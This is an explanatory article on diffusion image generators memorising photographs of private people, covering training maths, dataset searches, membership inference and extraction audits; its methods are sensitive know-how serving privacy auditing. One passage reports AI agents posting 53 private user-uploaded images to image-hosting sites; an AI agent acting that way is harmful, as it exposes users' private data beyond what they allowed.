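# Private individuals memorised by diffusion models

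## Two ways an image generator can remember a person

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers build one by training a neural network on an enormous number of captioned pictures, most of which automated programs have collected from the public web. Stable Diffusion, the openly released generator on which researchers have done much of the work in this field, learned from parts of LAION-5B, a public list of about five billion links to web images with captions. Famous people appear in that collection, and so do people whom nobody outside their own family or town would recognise. It even includes medical images of several patients, which somebody released unintentionally, as Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) note in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. (Later papers usually cite that work under the name of a co-author, Nicholas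 Carlini.)

An image generator trained on someone's photograph may retain nothing recoverable from it. If it does retain something, it may be able to output a near-copy of the photograph, or it may have learned the person's face well enough to draw new pictures of them. These abilities are separate, and a private individual may have reason to worry about only one of them.

### Training on noise

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from pictures. The other generators that became popular around 2022, such as DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Google's Imagen, were also diffusion models. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) sets out the training method that the later systems build on. In this method, the developers' software repeats one step a very large number of times.

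The software takes a picture $x_0$ from the training set and picks a time step $t$ at random between 1 and some maximum $T$ (Ho and colleagues used 1,000). It draws an array of random numbers $\varepsilon$, the same size as the picture, from a standard normal distribution. Then it mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as $t$ grows, so a larger $t$ means a fainter picture under heavier noise. In Ho and colleagues' schedule, the picture's weight, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, is about 0.28 halfway through and below 0.01 at the end, where a viewer would see only static.

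The network receives the noisy picture $x_t$, the time step $t$ and the caption $c$, and it outputs an estimate of the noise, $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, of which Stable Diffusion has 890 million. Training adjusts them to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,c,\,t,\,\varepsilon}\left[\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

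The expression inside the brackets is a squared error, the sum of the squared differences between each entry of the true noise and the corresponding entry of the estimated noise. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over training pictures with their captions, time steps and draws of noise. A network could instead predict the clean picture, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the two choices are mathematically equivalent, but predicting the noise is more common.

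Ho and colleagues' models took no text. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues added captions in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), which describes the design behind Stable Diffusion. A text encoder turns the caption into lists of numbers, and cross-attention layers inside the network let the features of each part of the picture draw on them. The design also uses a separate encoder to compress the picture to a much smaller array, and adds the noise to that array rather than to the pixels. A decoder turns the result back into pixels at the end. The compression is mild enough to reconstruct pictures faithfully, so it does not protect faces.

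The training loss falls whether a model learns what faces look like in general or stores one particular face. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) treats reproducing the training data as the theoretical optimum of this kind of training, and finds that real models approach it when the training set is small, but not detectably when it is large. A model trained on a web-sized collection will therefore have stored very few of the pictures, and the practical difficulty is finding out which ones.

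### From seed to picture

To generate, the software begins with pure noise, $x_T$. This random starting noise is the seed. The user's prompt takes the place of the caption $c$. The network estimates the noise in $x_T$, the software subtracts a portion of it, adds a little fresh noise, and goes round again until $t$ reaches zero:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - k_t\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad k_t = (1-\alpha_t)\big/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

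The number $\alpha_t$ belongs to a single step ($\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all of them up to $t$), $k_t$ sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract, $z$ is fresh noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much of that to add. Since generation starts from random numbers, the same prompt with two different seeds ordinarily produces two different pictures. If many seeds produce nearly the same picture, that is good reason to suspect a memorised photograph, and Nasr and colleagues based their search for such photographs on this.

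Most generators also exaggerate the effect of the prompt. The technique is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, and according to *Generative Models* (2026) DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted it. During training the software now and then replaces the caption with an empty one, at random, so that a single network learns to estimate noise both with a caption and without. During generation it makes both estimates at every step and combines them:

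$$\tilde\varepsilon = (1+w)\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - w\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ is the empty caption and $w$ is the guidance strength. With $w = 0$ the formula leaves the ordinary captioned estimate. The same formula often appears in another arrangement, for instance in *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025):

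$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big(\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big), \qquad s = 1 + w$$

In this version, the term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes, and guidance multiplies it by $s$. This makes the pictures fit the prompt more closely and vary less from seed to seed.

Guidance matters for memorisation because some prompts pull generation towards one stored photograph. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Wen and colleagues that memorised prompts steer generation more strongly than other prompts do, and in directions that do not depend on the seed. Because guidance multiplies the prompt's effect, it probably strengthens that pull too.

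### Barack Obama and Ann Graham Lotz

Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "A Photograph of Barack Obama" and got a recognisable picture of him that matched no photograph in the training set. They then gave the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, and got a near-exact copy of her Wikipedia portrait. The training set included that portrait with the caption "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz".

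To make "almost exactly" precise they measured the distance between two pictures $a$ and $b$ as

$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are corresponding pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 and $d$ is how many values there are. Identical pictures have distance 0. Saving a picture as a fairly low-quality JPEG moves it by about 0.02 on average. The Lotz output lay 0.031 from the training photograph, hardly more than the JPEG does, while even the four training photographs nearest to the Obama output were more than 0.3 away.

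The Lotz result is an example of image memorisation, a model's ability to output a near-copy of a specific training photograph. For their main experiment on Stable Diffusion, Nasr and colleagues set the threshold for a near-copy at 0.15, but also accepted a few outputs that missed it and were visibly copies. They count a photograph as extracted only if the procedure that recovers it never receives it as an input. The definition is deliberately strict, and the Obama picture does not meet it. They acknowledge that a model able to draw new, recognisable pictures of someone could still harm that person's privacy.

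Lotz is also a public figure. Nasr and colleagues chose to print only pictures of people who had knowingly put their images online, so the best-known illustration of image memorisation does not show a private individual. But the training loss is computed the same way for a private individual's portrait as for Lotz's.

The Obama result is identity memorisation, the ability to draw new, recognisable pictures of a real person from that person's name. Alper and colleagues contrast it with fabrication, in which a model given a name it has not learned, such as "Jolie Fuster" instead of "Jodie Foster", generates a plausible invented face. They ran 1,269 names from Wikipedia, each with a misspelt partner, through four models. They then compared the generated faces with a real photograph using face embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for two pictures of the same person. Resemblance rose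 with fame, measured in Wikipedia page views, but only moderately, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.53 depending on the model. For the least famous tenth, their test could barely distinguish the real names from the misspelt ones, scoring between 0.41 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

So most private names probably yield an invented face. This is an extrapolation, since even the most obscure people in the set have a Wikipedia article, and an average over the bottom tenth is weak evidence about any one of them. Even if it holds, a model may still have memorised photographs of private individuals. A network presumably needs to train on many different pictures of a person, labelled with their name, before it can generate a new likeness, but it may be able to copy a photograph after training on many duplicates of it. Even an obscure person can have one widely copied photograph.

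Sometimes an image generator copies only part of a training picture. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found outputs that matched a training picture everywhere except in certain fixed areas. The source was typically a shop's picture of a furnished room, which the seller had published many times with different carpets. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) reports a family of 65 such pictures in Stable Diffusion 2's training data, all of one room with different floorings. A prompt for one of them reproduces the room but not the particular flooring. This is template memorisation, the reproduction of a part shared by many similar training images while the rest varies. When a clothing shop publishes the same picture with different T-shirt prints, the shared part is the person wearing the T-shirt.

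Researchers define "template" memorisation differently. *Finding NeMo* (2024) classes a memorised prompt as template whenever the best of ten outputs scores 0.7 or less on an automatic measure of similarity to the original, without checking that any region stayed fixed. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (2024) adds an intermediate class for prompts that return images matching a subset of the training pictures. Counts of "template" cases from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

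### Who counts as private

A private individual is someone who is not a public figure and whose name an image service has no reason to put on a list. This definition is easy to apply to most people, but some cases are borderline.

Social-media companies have had to define who is a public figure for their own purposes. Meta's *Restricting accounts of public figures during civil unrest* counts as public figures state and national officials, candidates for those offices, people with over one million followers, and people who receive substantial news coverage. A town councillor or headteacher whom a whole district knows by sight is private by that rule. European data protection authorities used a looser rule for searches of a person's name. LSE Media Policy Project's *Implementing the “right to be forgotten”* reports that they looked for "a degree of media exposure" that comes with someone's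 functions or commitments, which the councillor may well have.

People known for a single event are neither clearly public nor clearly private. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy puts those who became famous involuntarily into a class of "limited scope" public figures, together with people known mainly for activism or journalism, and gives them some of the protections of private adults. Facebook's *Definition of Public Figures* (2021), which recommended the class, left each decision to staff. According to Arab News' *Facebook to change rules on attacking public figures on its platforms*, the company placed George Floyd in the class but declined to share a list of the others. An image service would have the same trouble deciding whom to put on its own list, and would have less warning, because a previously unknown accident victim can appear in the same photograph across news sites within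 a day.

Shop models are unusual in a different way, because their faces are widely published without their names. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, point out that someone who agreed to one use of a photograph may neither expect nor approve of another. Having a Wikipedia article also does not fully settle whether someone is a public figure. The least-viewed people in Alper and colleagues' range had pages that drew about ten views in the count for 1 January 2026, against nearly a hundred thousand for Shakira. They are public by Wikipedia's criteria, but they are probably not on any service's list.

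### Safeguards that start from a name or a face

A name block is a safeguard that refuses or rewrites requests that name a listed or recognised person. It does not change the trained model.

Identity erasure changes the trained model itself to try to stop it from drawing a chosen person. Whoever does this must first specify the person, by name or by likeness.

Either safeguard might have dealt with the Lotz portrait, because her name was in both the caption and the prompt. But a photograph of a private individual can have a caption that doesn't name them. Yarkoni and colleagues found that the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" makes one model generate a real person's face, and a name block wouldn't stop that prompt because it contains no name.

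A model can memorise a picture without text that describes it, or without any text at all. Nasr and colleagues trained small diffusion models with no text input on CIFAR-10, a standard research set of thumbnail pictures of animals and vehicles, and the models still reproduced some of their training pictures. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* reports that attaching random labels to the same kind of data raised the share of copies among the outputs from zero to more than 65%. Neither experiment involved photographs of people.

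A model can reproduce a photograph of a private individual even when the prompt doesn't ask for their name or face, so a safeguard that starts from a name or a face may not prevent it.

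## Finding out whether a private person's photograph is in the training data

A model can only have memorised a photograph that it trained on, so someone worried about a particular photograph can start by looking for it in the dataset the model's developers used. Finding it there doesn't show that the model memorised it, because a model trained on a web-sized collection memorises very few of the pictures. The model may not even have trained on the photograph, since developers may use only part of a list such as LAION-5B and can download only the pictures whose links still work.

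If the developer has published a list of the training data, people can search it by text, by picture or, with much more work, by face. Otherwise, they can only run tests on the model.

### Searching by text

The simplest search is for the person's name in the dataset's captions. In LAION-5B and in CommonPool, a similar list of 12.8 billion entries that researchers released in 2023, the captions are usually the alternative text that websites attach to pictures for accessibility. The search needs only the list, so it works even after the picture has disappeared from the web. When Hong, Hutson and colleagues tried to download 12.8 million CommonPool pictures for *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), 21.4% of the links failed, but the captions and addresses were still readable.

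Image URLs are worth searching too. Human Rights Watch found children in LAION-5B whose names appeared in the picture's caption or URL. A family that once posted photographs on a blog could search for the blog's address, although this would miss copies on other sites.

A name search misses photographs that don't come with a name, which probably include most photographs of private individuals. Searching for a description can help. The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample* reports that photographs of patients turn up in LAION-5B under the names of diseases. LAION's developers provided a text-search website and recommended it to people looking for their own pictures. Hong and colleagues report that the site has closed, so people now have to run the code themselves to use the tool.

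### Searching by picture

In September 2022 a Californian artist who goes by the name Lapine uploaded a recent photograph of herself to Have I Been Trained, a website for searching LAION-5B. The site returned two before-and-after photographs of her face that her surgeon had taken in 2013. She had authorised them only for the surgeon's private use. He died in 2018, and she suspects the photographs left his practice afterwards. Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022) confirmed from her records that the dataset referred to medical photographs of her, and reported thousands of similar photographs of other patients.

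A name search would have failed, because nothing connected Lapine's name to the photographs. She didn't need copies of them to run an image search, because a picture taken years later was similar enough. But reverse image searches generally rank pictures by overall similarity, so searching with a close-up of a face is probably a poor way to find the same person at the back of a school photograph, even though it works well for finding other close-ups.

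The case is listed as *Incident 465* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. An earlier version of the entry was titled "Generative Models Reportedly Trained on Dataset Containing Private Medical Photos". The current title and summary state only that the photographs were in the dataset, which is all the evidence supports. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, told Ars Technica that Stable Diffusion does not output exact copies of its training data. The Lotz portrait shows that this is not true in general, but neither account reports that any model has reproduced Lapine's photographs.

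### Searching by face

A face search would compute a face embedding for the person and compare it with an embedding for every face in the dataset. In principle it could find the person even in different clothes, at a different age, or with an unrelated caption. But somebody would first have to download billions of pictures and process all the faces.

CommonPool's curators have unintentionally made a face search easier. Their list of images gives the position of each face that their software detected, so that the download program can blur it. Hong and colleagues point out that anyone can use the same positions to cut the faces out. However, the program blurs faces by default, and a face search on a blurred copy would be much less likely to succeed.

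PimEyes, a commercial service, searches the open web by face, and Ars Technica mentions it as an easy way to identify someone from a photograph. A match gives the person a web address to look up in the public list, but is not itself evidence that the photograph is in any training set. The drawback is that people can also use face search to find pictures of others, a concern Hong and colleagues raise even about LAION's text search.

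### Children's photographs in LAION-5B

The Human Rights Watch researchers searched for photographs of children. In 2024 they reported finding 170 of Brazilian children from at least ten states, and then 190 of Australian children (*Australia*). The children were plainly private individuals. One caption gave the full names and ages of two small boys in Perth and the name of their preschool, and the researchers could find no other information about the boys online.

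Human Rights Watch found 170 photographs of Brazilian children after reviewing less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion entries, or fewer than 5,850. It is surely right that the true number is higher, but nobody can calulate that number from these figures, because the reviewed entries can't be treated as a random sample. The announcements don't explain how the researchers chose what to look at, but people searching for photographs of Brazilian children would sensibly look where they expected to find some. Scaling up from 170 in 5,850 would give 170 million such photographs, about one entry in every 34, which is hard to believe of a worldwide collection.

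LAION confirmed that the photographs were in the dataset and promised to remove them, but disputed that models could reproduce personal data verbatim. It had already withdrawn LAION-5B in December 2023, after a researcher at Stanford found child sexual abuse material in it, and it released a cleaned version in August 2024. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* confirms that the new release does not contain the photographs the organisation had reported, which by then showed 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children. Photographs that nobody reported may still be there, and the removal did not change models already trained on the old version.

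### The CommonPool audit

Hong and colleagues used a random sample of CommonPool. The dataset's curators offer a small version, 12.8 million entries drawn at random from the full 12.8 billion, which the team downloaded in April 2025 with the default settings. They used software to flag possible names, identity numbers and similar details in the captions and in any text visible in the pictures. The software produced many false alarms, such as random strings of digits flagged as account numbers, so the researchers inspected the flagged entries themselves and counted only those they could confirm.

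The team found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates, though the birth certificates belonged mainly to celebrities. One picture showed a child's passport, and another showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. About 102,000 photographs had location tags in the hidden data saved by the camera. The team re-read 5,000 of these and found precise coordinates in 28.6%. Roughly 6% of those with precise coordinates also contained someone's full name.

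The count of résumés is the most informative about private individuals, because Hong and colleagues checked that the people existed. A keyword search found 3,770 entries, and they were able to download 3,634. After discarding illegible documents, obvious fakes and pictures of other things, they had 805. They then looked for each person online, and accepted a match only if the résumé and a public profile or news item shared at least three details, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. This left 168 résumés in a sample that is a thousandth of the dataset, so the whole should contain about 168,000, with a reported range of 136,000 to 200,000. Many of the 168 included a photograph of the person. Twenty had copies on more than one image-hosting site, so deleting the original may leave other copies online.

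The team also tested the automatic blurring. They ran a second face detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random pictures. It detected a face in 1,445 pictures where CommonPool's own detector had found none. The researchers looked at all of these and counted 854 with real human faces, 357 with drawings and 234 with no face.

To get from 854 pictures to an estimate for the dataset, start with the proportion in the sample:

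$$\hat p = \frac{854}{100{,}000} = 0.00854$$

Multiplying by 12.8 billion gives about 109 million pictures with faces that the blurring missed. Another random 100,000 pictures would have given a slightly different count. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.00854 \times 0.99146}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.00029$$

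The standard error is about 3.7 million pictures across the whole dataset. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 102 to 117 million.

Hong and colleagues published a wider interval, 100 to 119 million, because they applied a Bonferroni correction. When several 95% intervals are reported, the chance that at least one is wrong exceeds 5%, so the correction divides the permitted 5% among them. The paper reports three intervals, for faces, résumés and entries from children's websites. Each is allowed a third of the 5%, so it extends 2.39 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. This gives 100.4 to 118.2 million, which rounds outwards to the published figures.

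This interval accounts only for sampling error. Rekognition misses faces too, and the team left out pictures in which CommonPool's detector had found some of the faces but not all, so the true number of pictures with an unblurred face is probably higher. However, most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, which is too small to recognise easily. Only 52 of the 854 pictures came with a name. By the same arithmetic, the full dataset would contain around 6.7 million pictures with a missed face and a name, some of them of public figures.

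Nobody outside the companies knows whether any popular commercial generator trained on CommonPool. The dataset's curators intended it for academic research, but they say it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, which developers of commercial generators have used.

### Membership inference when the data are closed

Developers of deployed models typically don't disclose their training data, as *DIME* (2026) notes, so a private individual has no list to search. Membership inference tests whether a given image was in a model's training data. The usual version relies on the training loss, which should be lower for images the model trained on than for images it didn't. The tester computes the loss for the candidate photograph alone, at one chosen time step $t$, and averages it over several draws of noise.

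The simplest test counts a photograph as part of the training set if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. This can produce false positives, because an image that is easy to model, such as a plain blue sky, can have a low loss even if the model didn't train on it.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, the 2023 paper that also describes the Lotz portrait, Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues therefore compared each picture with itself. They trained 16 diffusion models on CIFAR-10, the set of thumbnails, giving each model a random half. For any one picture, some of the models had trained on it and the others had not. They fitted a normal distribution to the losses in each group, and then asked which of the two better explained the loss $\ell$ from the model under test:

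$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\ell;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\ell;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

A large $\Lambda$ suggests that the model trained on the picture. The test depends heavily on the amount of noise, because the estimate is easy for any picture when there is very little noise and too hard for all of them when there is too much. The test worked best with $t$ between 50 and 300 out of 1,000. At $t = 100$ it identified 71% of the members while wrongly flagging 1% of the non-members. With only 0.1% false positives allowed, averaging over more draws of noise and over mirror images raised the share of members found from 7% to 44%.

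The meaning of a positive result also depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the photograph was in the training data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, half of the pictures were members, and about 99% of the flagged pictures were members. If only one in a thousand candidate photographs had been in the training set, the same error rates would mean that only about 7% of the flagged photographs were members. The probability is higher for a photograph known to have been on a public website for years.

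There are several reasons not to expect the CIFAR-10 rates from a commercial generator:

- The method needs comparison models, trained in the same way as the target. Carlini and colleagues put the cost of training a single large diffusion model in the millions of dollars.
- Their models trained on a tiny dataset, and the test grew stronger as training went on. The share of members found, at 1% false positives, rose from 7% to nearly 100% as the quality of the generated pictures improved. *Unveiling Structural Memorization* (2024) argues that a model trained on billions of images cannot possibly retain all their pixel information, and proposes a test based on the coarser structure of a picture instead.
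- The hardest CIFAR-10 pictures to classify all had duplicates, because a model that has trained on one copy treats the other as familiar too. The web is full of copies. For a private individual this may not matter, since a model that trained on any copy has trained on the photograph, but it makes error rates hard to measure.
- The tester needs the model's weights, or at least its loss, and a company that offers its generator through a website provides neither. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) describes a test that works without knowledge of the model's internals and can handle a single image.

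A photograph is easier to detect in the training data when someone has fine-tuned the generator, meaning trained it further on a small set of pictures, perhaps of one group of people. Holme, Storgaard and Bigdeli (2025) note in *Membership Inference Attacks for Face Images Against Fine-Tuned Latent Diffusion Models* that fine-tuned models easily overfit, which makes the pictures they were trained on easier to identify. They call this a pitfall for researchers, because results from fine-tuned models can make a test appear better than it is.

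Neither outcome of the test shows whether the model can output the photograph. Carlini and colleagues recovered near-copies of only 2.5% of the dataset from similar CIFAR-10 models, far below the share of training images they could detect. A negative result also does not prove that a picture was excluded from training, as *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns.

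### Testing for a person instead of a photograph

Someone who doesn't know which of their photographs a company might have collected needs a different test. Vora, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models*, tried to establish whether any picture of a given person was in the training data, using other pictures of that person. They covered parts of the face in each picture, added noise, and had the model reconstruct it. They then combined the average reconstruction error $\mu_E$ and its variability $\sigma_E$ into a score:

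$$S = e^{-(\mu_E+\sigma_E)}$$

A score of 0.5 or more counts as a yes. With eight photographs per person, the test was right 92% of the time for a model trained on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a research set of faces from the internet, and 78% of the time for one trained on CelebA, a larger set of celebrity photographs.

These numbers are of little use to a private individual. The models generated only faces, and the testers had full access to them. Accuracy also doesn't show the false-positive rate, which matters most to someone about to accuse a company. Of the 5,749 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, only 1,680 have more than one photograph, so anyone with eight must be among the most photographed. The paper is also inconsistent about whether photographs of the same person could appear in both the training and test data. One passage allows this and another rules it out. If the first is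 correct, some of the people who were supposedly absent from the training data were in it.

Webster and Furon (2025), in *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, cite more conclusive results for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Earlier tests on CLIP reliably showed whether a person's name and image had been in its training data. CLIP doesn't generate pictures, so the same tests may not work on a diffusion model.

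### Photographs that users upload

Some training photographs were never on the public web. OpenAI keeps images that people upload to ChatGPT and trains on some of them, after a process meant to remove names, contact details and metadata. In September 2026 it disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had posted 53 user-provided images to image-hosting sites, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users*. This was a leak of stored files rather than memorisation, because no image generator had recreated the pictures from its training.

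A private individual has almost no way to find out about such an image. No public list includes it, and OpenAI said it could not notify the users because its technical approach and privacy policy prevent it from tracing the images to them. OpenAI had persuaded the hosting sites to remove most of the 53 images and was still working on the rest. The agents had posted the images at unlisted links, which do little to prevent automated collection. Human Rights Watch found that the Australian photographs in LAION-5B included a close-up of two boys from a YouTube video that its creator had set to "unlisted".

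## Testing whether a model reproduces a training photograph

To test whether a model has memorised a photograph, someone has to generate pictures and check whether any of them reproduce it. Anyone who can send prompts to the model can try this, even without access to its training data. Choosing good prompts is harder, as is deciding how similar a picture must be to count as a copy. Most later work builds on the method that Carlini and colleagues used in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) to search Stable Diffusion for near-copies like the Lotz portrait.

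### The Stable Diffusion audit

Carlini and colleagues describe their method as an attack by someone who knows captions from the training data but hasn't seen the pictures. They see it mainly as a way to measure how much training data can be extracted from a model, so it can also serve as an audit. They applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4, which they say was trained on 160 million pictures.

1. **Choose captions.** The researchers wanted the most duplicated pictures, because a model is far more likely to memorise those. Comparing 160 million pictures pixel by pixel would have taken too much computing, so they used CLIP to turn each picture into a list of 512 numbers and compared the lists. They kept the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures.
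2. **Generate.** They used each caption as a prompt 500 times, with a different seed each time, which made 175 million pictures. To save time they removed the noise in fewer, larger steps. This was about ten times faster and made the pictures somewhat worse.
3. **Look for groups.** For each caption, their software linked any two of the 500 outputs that nearly matched. If at least ten outputs were all linked to one another, it flagged the caption. The researchers chose the number ten by hand, to keep false alarms at an acceptable level.
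4. **Compare with the original.** Up to this point the procedure uses only captions. The researchers then measured the distance between the flagged output and the training picture, and counted a near-copy if it was 0.15 or less.

The distance in step 4 is $\ell_2$, the normalised pixel difference that put the Lotz output 0.031 from her portrait. It works badly in step 3, because many outputs have the same grey background and therefore lie close together whatever is in front of it. For that step the researchers cut each picture, 512 pixels square, into 16 tiles of 128 by 128 pixels, and used the distance between the worst-matching pair of tiles:

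$$d_{\text{tile}}(a,b) = \max_{1\le j\le 16}\ \ell_2\big(a^{(j)},\, b^{(j)}\big)$$

Here $a^{(j)}$ and $b^{(j)}$ are the tiles in position $j$ of the two pictures. Suppose the pictures have the same plain background in 15 of their 16 tiles and different objects in the remaining tile, where the distance is 0.5. The distance over the whole image is $\sqrt{0.5^2/16} = 0.125$, so the pictures would count as near-copies at the 0.15 threshold, even though the tile distance is 0.5.

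### Counts and rates

The audit found 94 pictures within the 0.15 threshold, and the researchers confirmed by eye that all were near-copies. They also looked through the 1,000 outputs that the method ranked highest and found 13 more copies that fell outside the threshold. The preprint of January 2023 gives the total as 109, but its own figures add up to 107. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) repeats the wrong total.

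In 58% of the extracted pictures the main subject was a recognisable person. Most of the others were products for sale, logos and posters.

The researchers also tested Imagen, a larger Google model that was not public. They used only the 1,000 most duplicated captions, again with 500 outputs each, and identified 23 memorised pictures.

| | Captions tried | Copies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, by distance alone | 350,000 | 94 | 0.027%, or 1 in 3,700 |
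| Stable Diffusion 1.4, by distance or by eye | 350,000 | 107 | 0.031%, or 1 in 3,300 |
| The same, recognisable person as main subject | 350,000 | about 62 | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600 |
| Imagen | 1,000 | 23 | 2.3%, or 1 in 43 |

The figure of 62 assumes that the 58% refers to all 107 copies.

Imagen's rate is about 75 times Stable Diffusion's. Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in model size, training time and dataset size, but some of it may come from the choice of captions. Imagen was tested with captions from its 1,000 most duplicated pictures, a more extreme group than the 350,000 used for Stable Diffusion. If all 107 of Stable Diffusion's copies had come from its top 1,000, its rate for that group would have been 10.7%, higher than Imagen's. The published counts don't show where in the ranking the copies came from.

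The chance that a model has memorised a random person's photograph should be much lower than either rate, because the researchers picked the photographs most likely to be memorised and prompted the model with their exact captions. Dividing 107 by all 160 million training pictures gives about one in 1.5 million, but this is a minimum, because nobody tested the other 159.65 million. The rates also count photographs rather than people, and one person may appear in hundreds of photographs.

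Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that using the exact caption tests the worst case. An ordinary user is unlikely to type the caption of a stranger's holiday photograph. But they point out that some sensitive pictures, such as annotated medical images, may have captions in a common format that is easy to guess.

### Private people among the copies

Carlini and colleagues do not break down the 58% any further, so the paper does not show how many of those 62 or so people were private individuals. For ethical reasons, they printed only photographs of public figures, and they printed none of the Imagen copies because part of that model's training data was not public. Heavily duplicated portraits probably show celebrities more often than private individuals, but stock photographs and shop pictures are also widely copied, and the people in them are often unknown.

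Webster released the captions found in a later search of the same model. A reader could roughly count the private individuals by sorting the names in those captions into public figures and private people, though captions that name nobody would be harder to classify.

This gap matters for the dispute over the children's photographs in LAION-5B. Human Rights Watch reported in a 2024 submission to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child that LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, disputed that models trained on it could reproduce personal data verbatim. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION data and reproduced the Lotz portrait, so LAION's position is wrong as a general statement. LAION could reply that "verbatim" means identical in every pixel, but that distinction would not help the person in the picture.

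Human Rights Watch also claims more than its sources support. It told the committee that models can reproduce identical copies of their training material, "including medical records and photos of real people", citing the paper by Carlini and colleagues and the Ars Technica report on Lapine's surgical photographs. The paper reports near-copies of photographs of real people but no extracted medical records, and the Ars Technica report is about photographs in the dataset. The submission describes no test of a model on the children's own photographs, so it remains unknown whether Stable Diffusion can reproduce any of them.

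### Random captions and single steps

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, but didn't select for duplicated pictures. They took 9,000 captions at random from a subset of 12 million training pictures, generated images from them, and searched the whole subset for the closest match to each output. To measure similarity they used SSCD, a neural network built to detect copies, which turns each picture into a list of numbers. The score measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 meaning the same direction. Two copies should score close to 1 even if someone has cropped or recoloured one of them.

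About 170 outputs, or 1.9%, scored above 0.5 against some training picture. This is some 60 times the rate in the Carlini audit, even though the captions were random. The rate is higher mainly because Somepalli and colleagues defined copying much more broadly. An output counted if it repeated one object or the background of any training picture in the subset. None of the outputs matched the picture whose caption had served as the prompt, so testing a photograph only with its own caption may miss copying that a different caption would reveal.

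Their figure is also an undercount, because the 12 million pictures they searched made up less than 0.6% of the training data. One output reproduced Munch's *The Scream*, which was in the training data but outside the part they searched.

Webster looked for a cheaper test. With an ordinary prompt, the model's first estimate of the picture, made from pure noise, is a blur. With a memorised caption the picture is often recognisable after a single step. Webster measured how much the network changes the noise in that step:

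$$\text{DCS}(c) = \lVert \sigma_1\varepsilon - D(\sigma_1\varepsilon, c)\rVert^2$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise, $\sigma_1$ scales it up, and $D$ is the network's estimate of the clean picture for caption $c$. A high score means the network immediately turned the noise into something definite. A second version of the test needs only the output pictures. It generates four pictures from different seeds, using one step for each, and checks whether edges appear in the same places. Webster estimates that this takes one two-thousandth of the computation used in the Carlini audit.

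Webster ran the first version on the two million most duplicated captions, then examined the outputs for the highest-scoring ones. For the first generation of Stable Diffusion, this produced 71 exact copies, 45 templates and 37 "retrieved" copies, in which the output matched a training picture other than the one the caption belonged to. The threshold for an exact copy was 0.12, applied to a squared difference, which Webster describes as slightly more relaxed than the 0.15 threshold. Webster checked only the top of the ranking, so 71 out of two million is not a meaningful rate. Webster concludes that real systems can copy training pictures but that it "appears to happen very rarely".

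### False alarms

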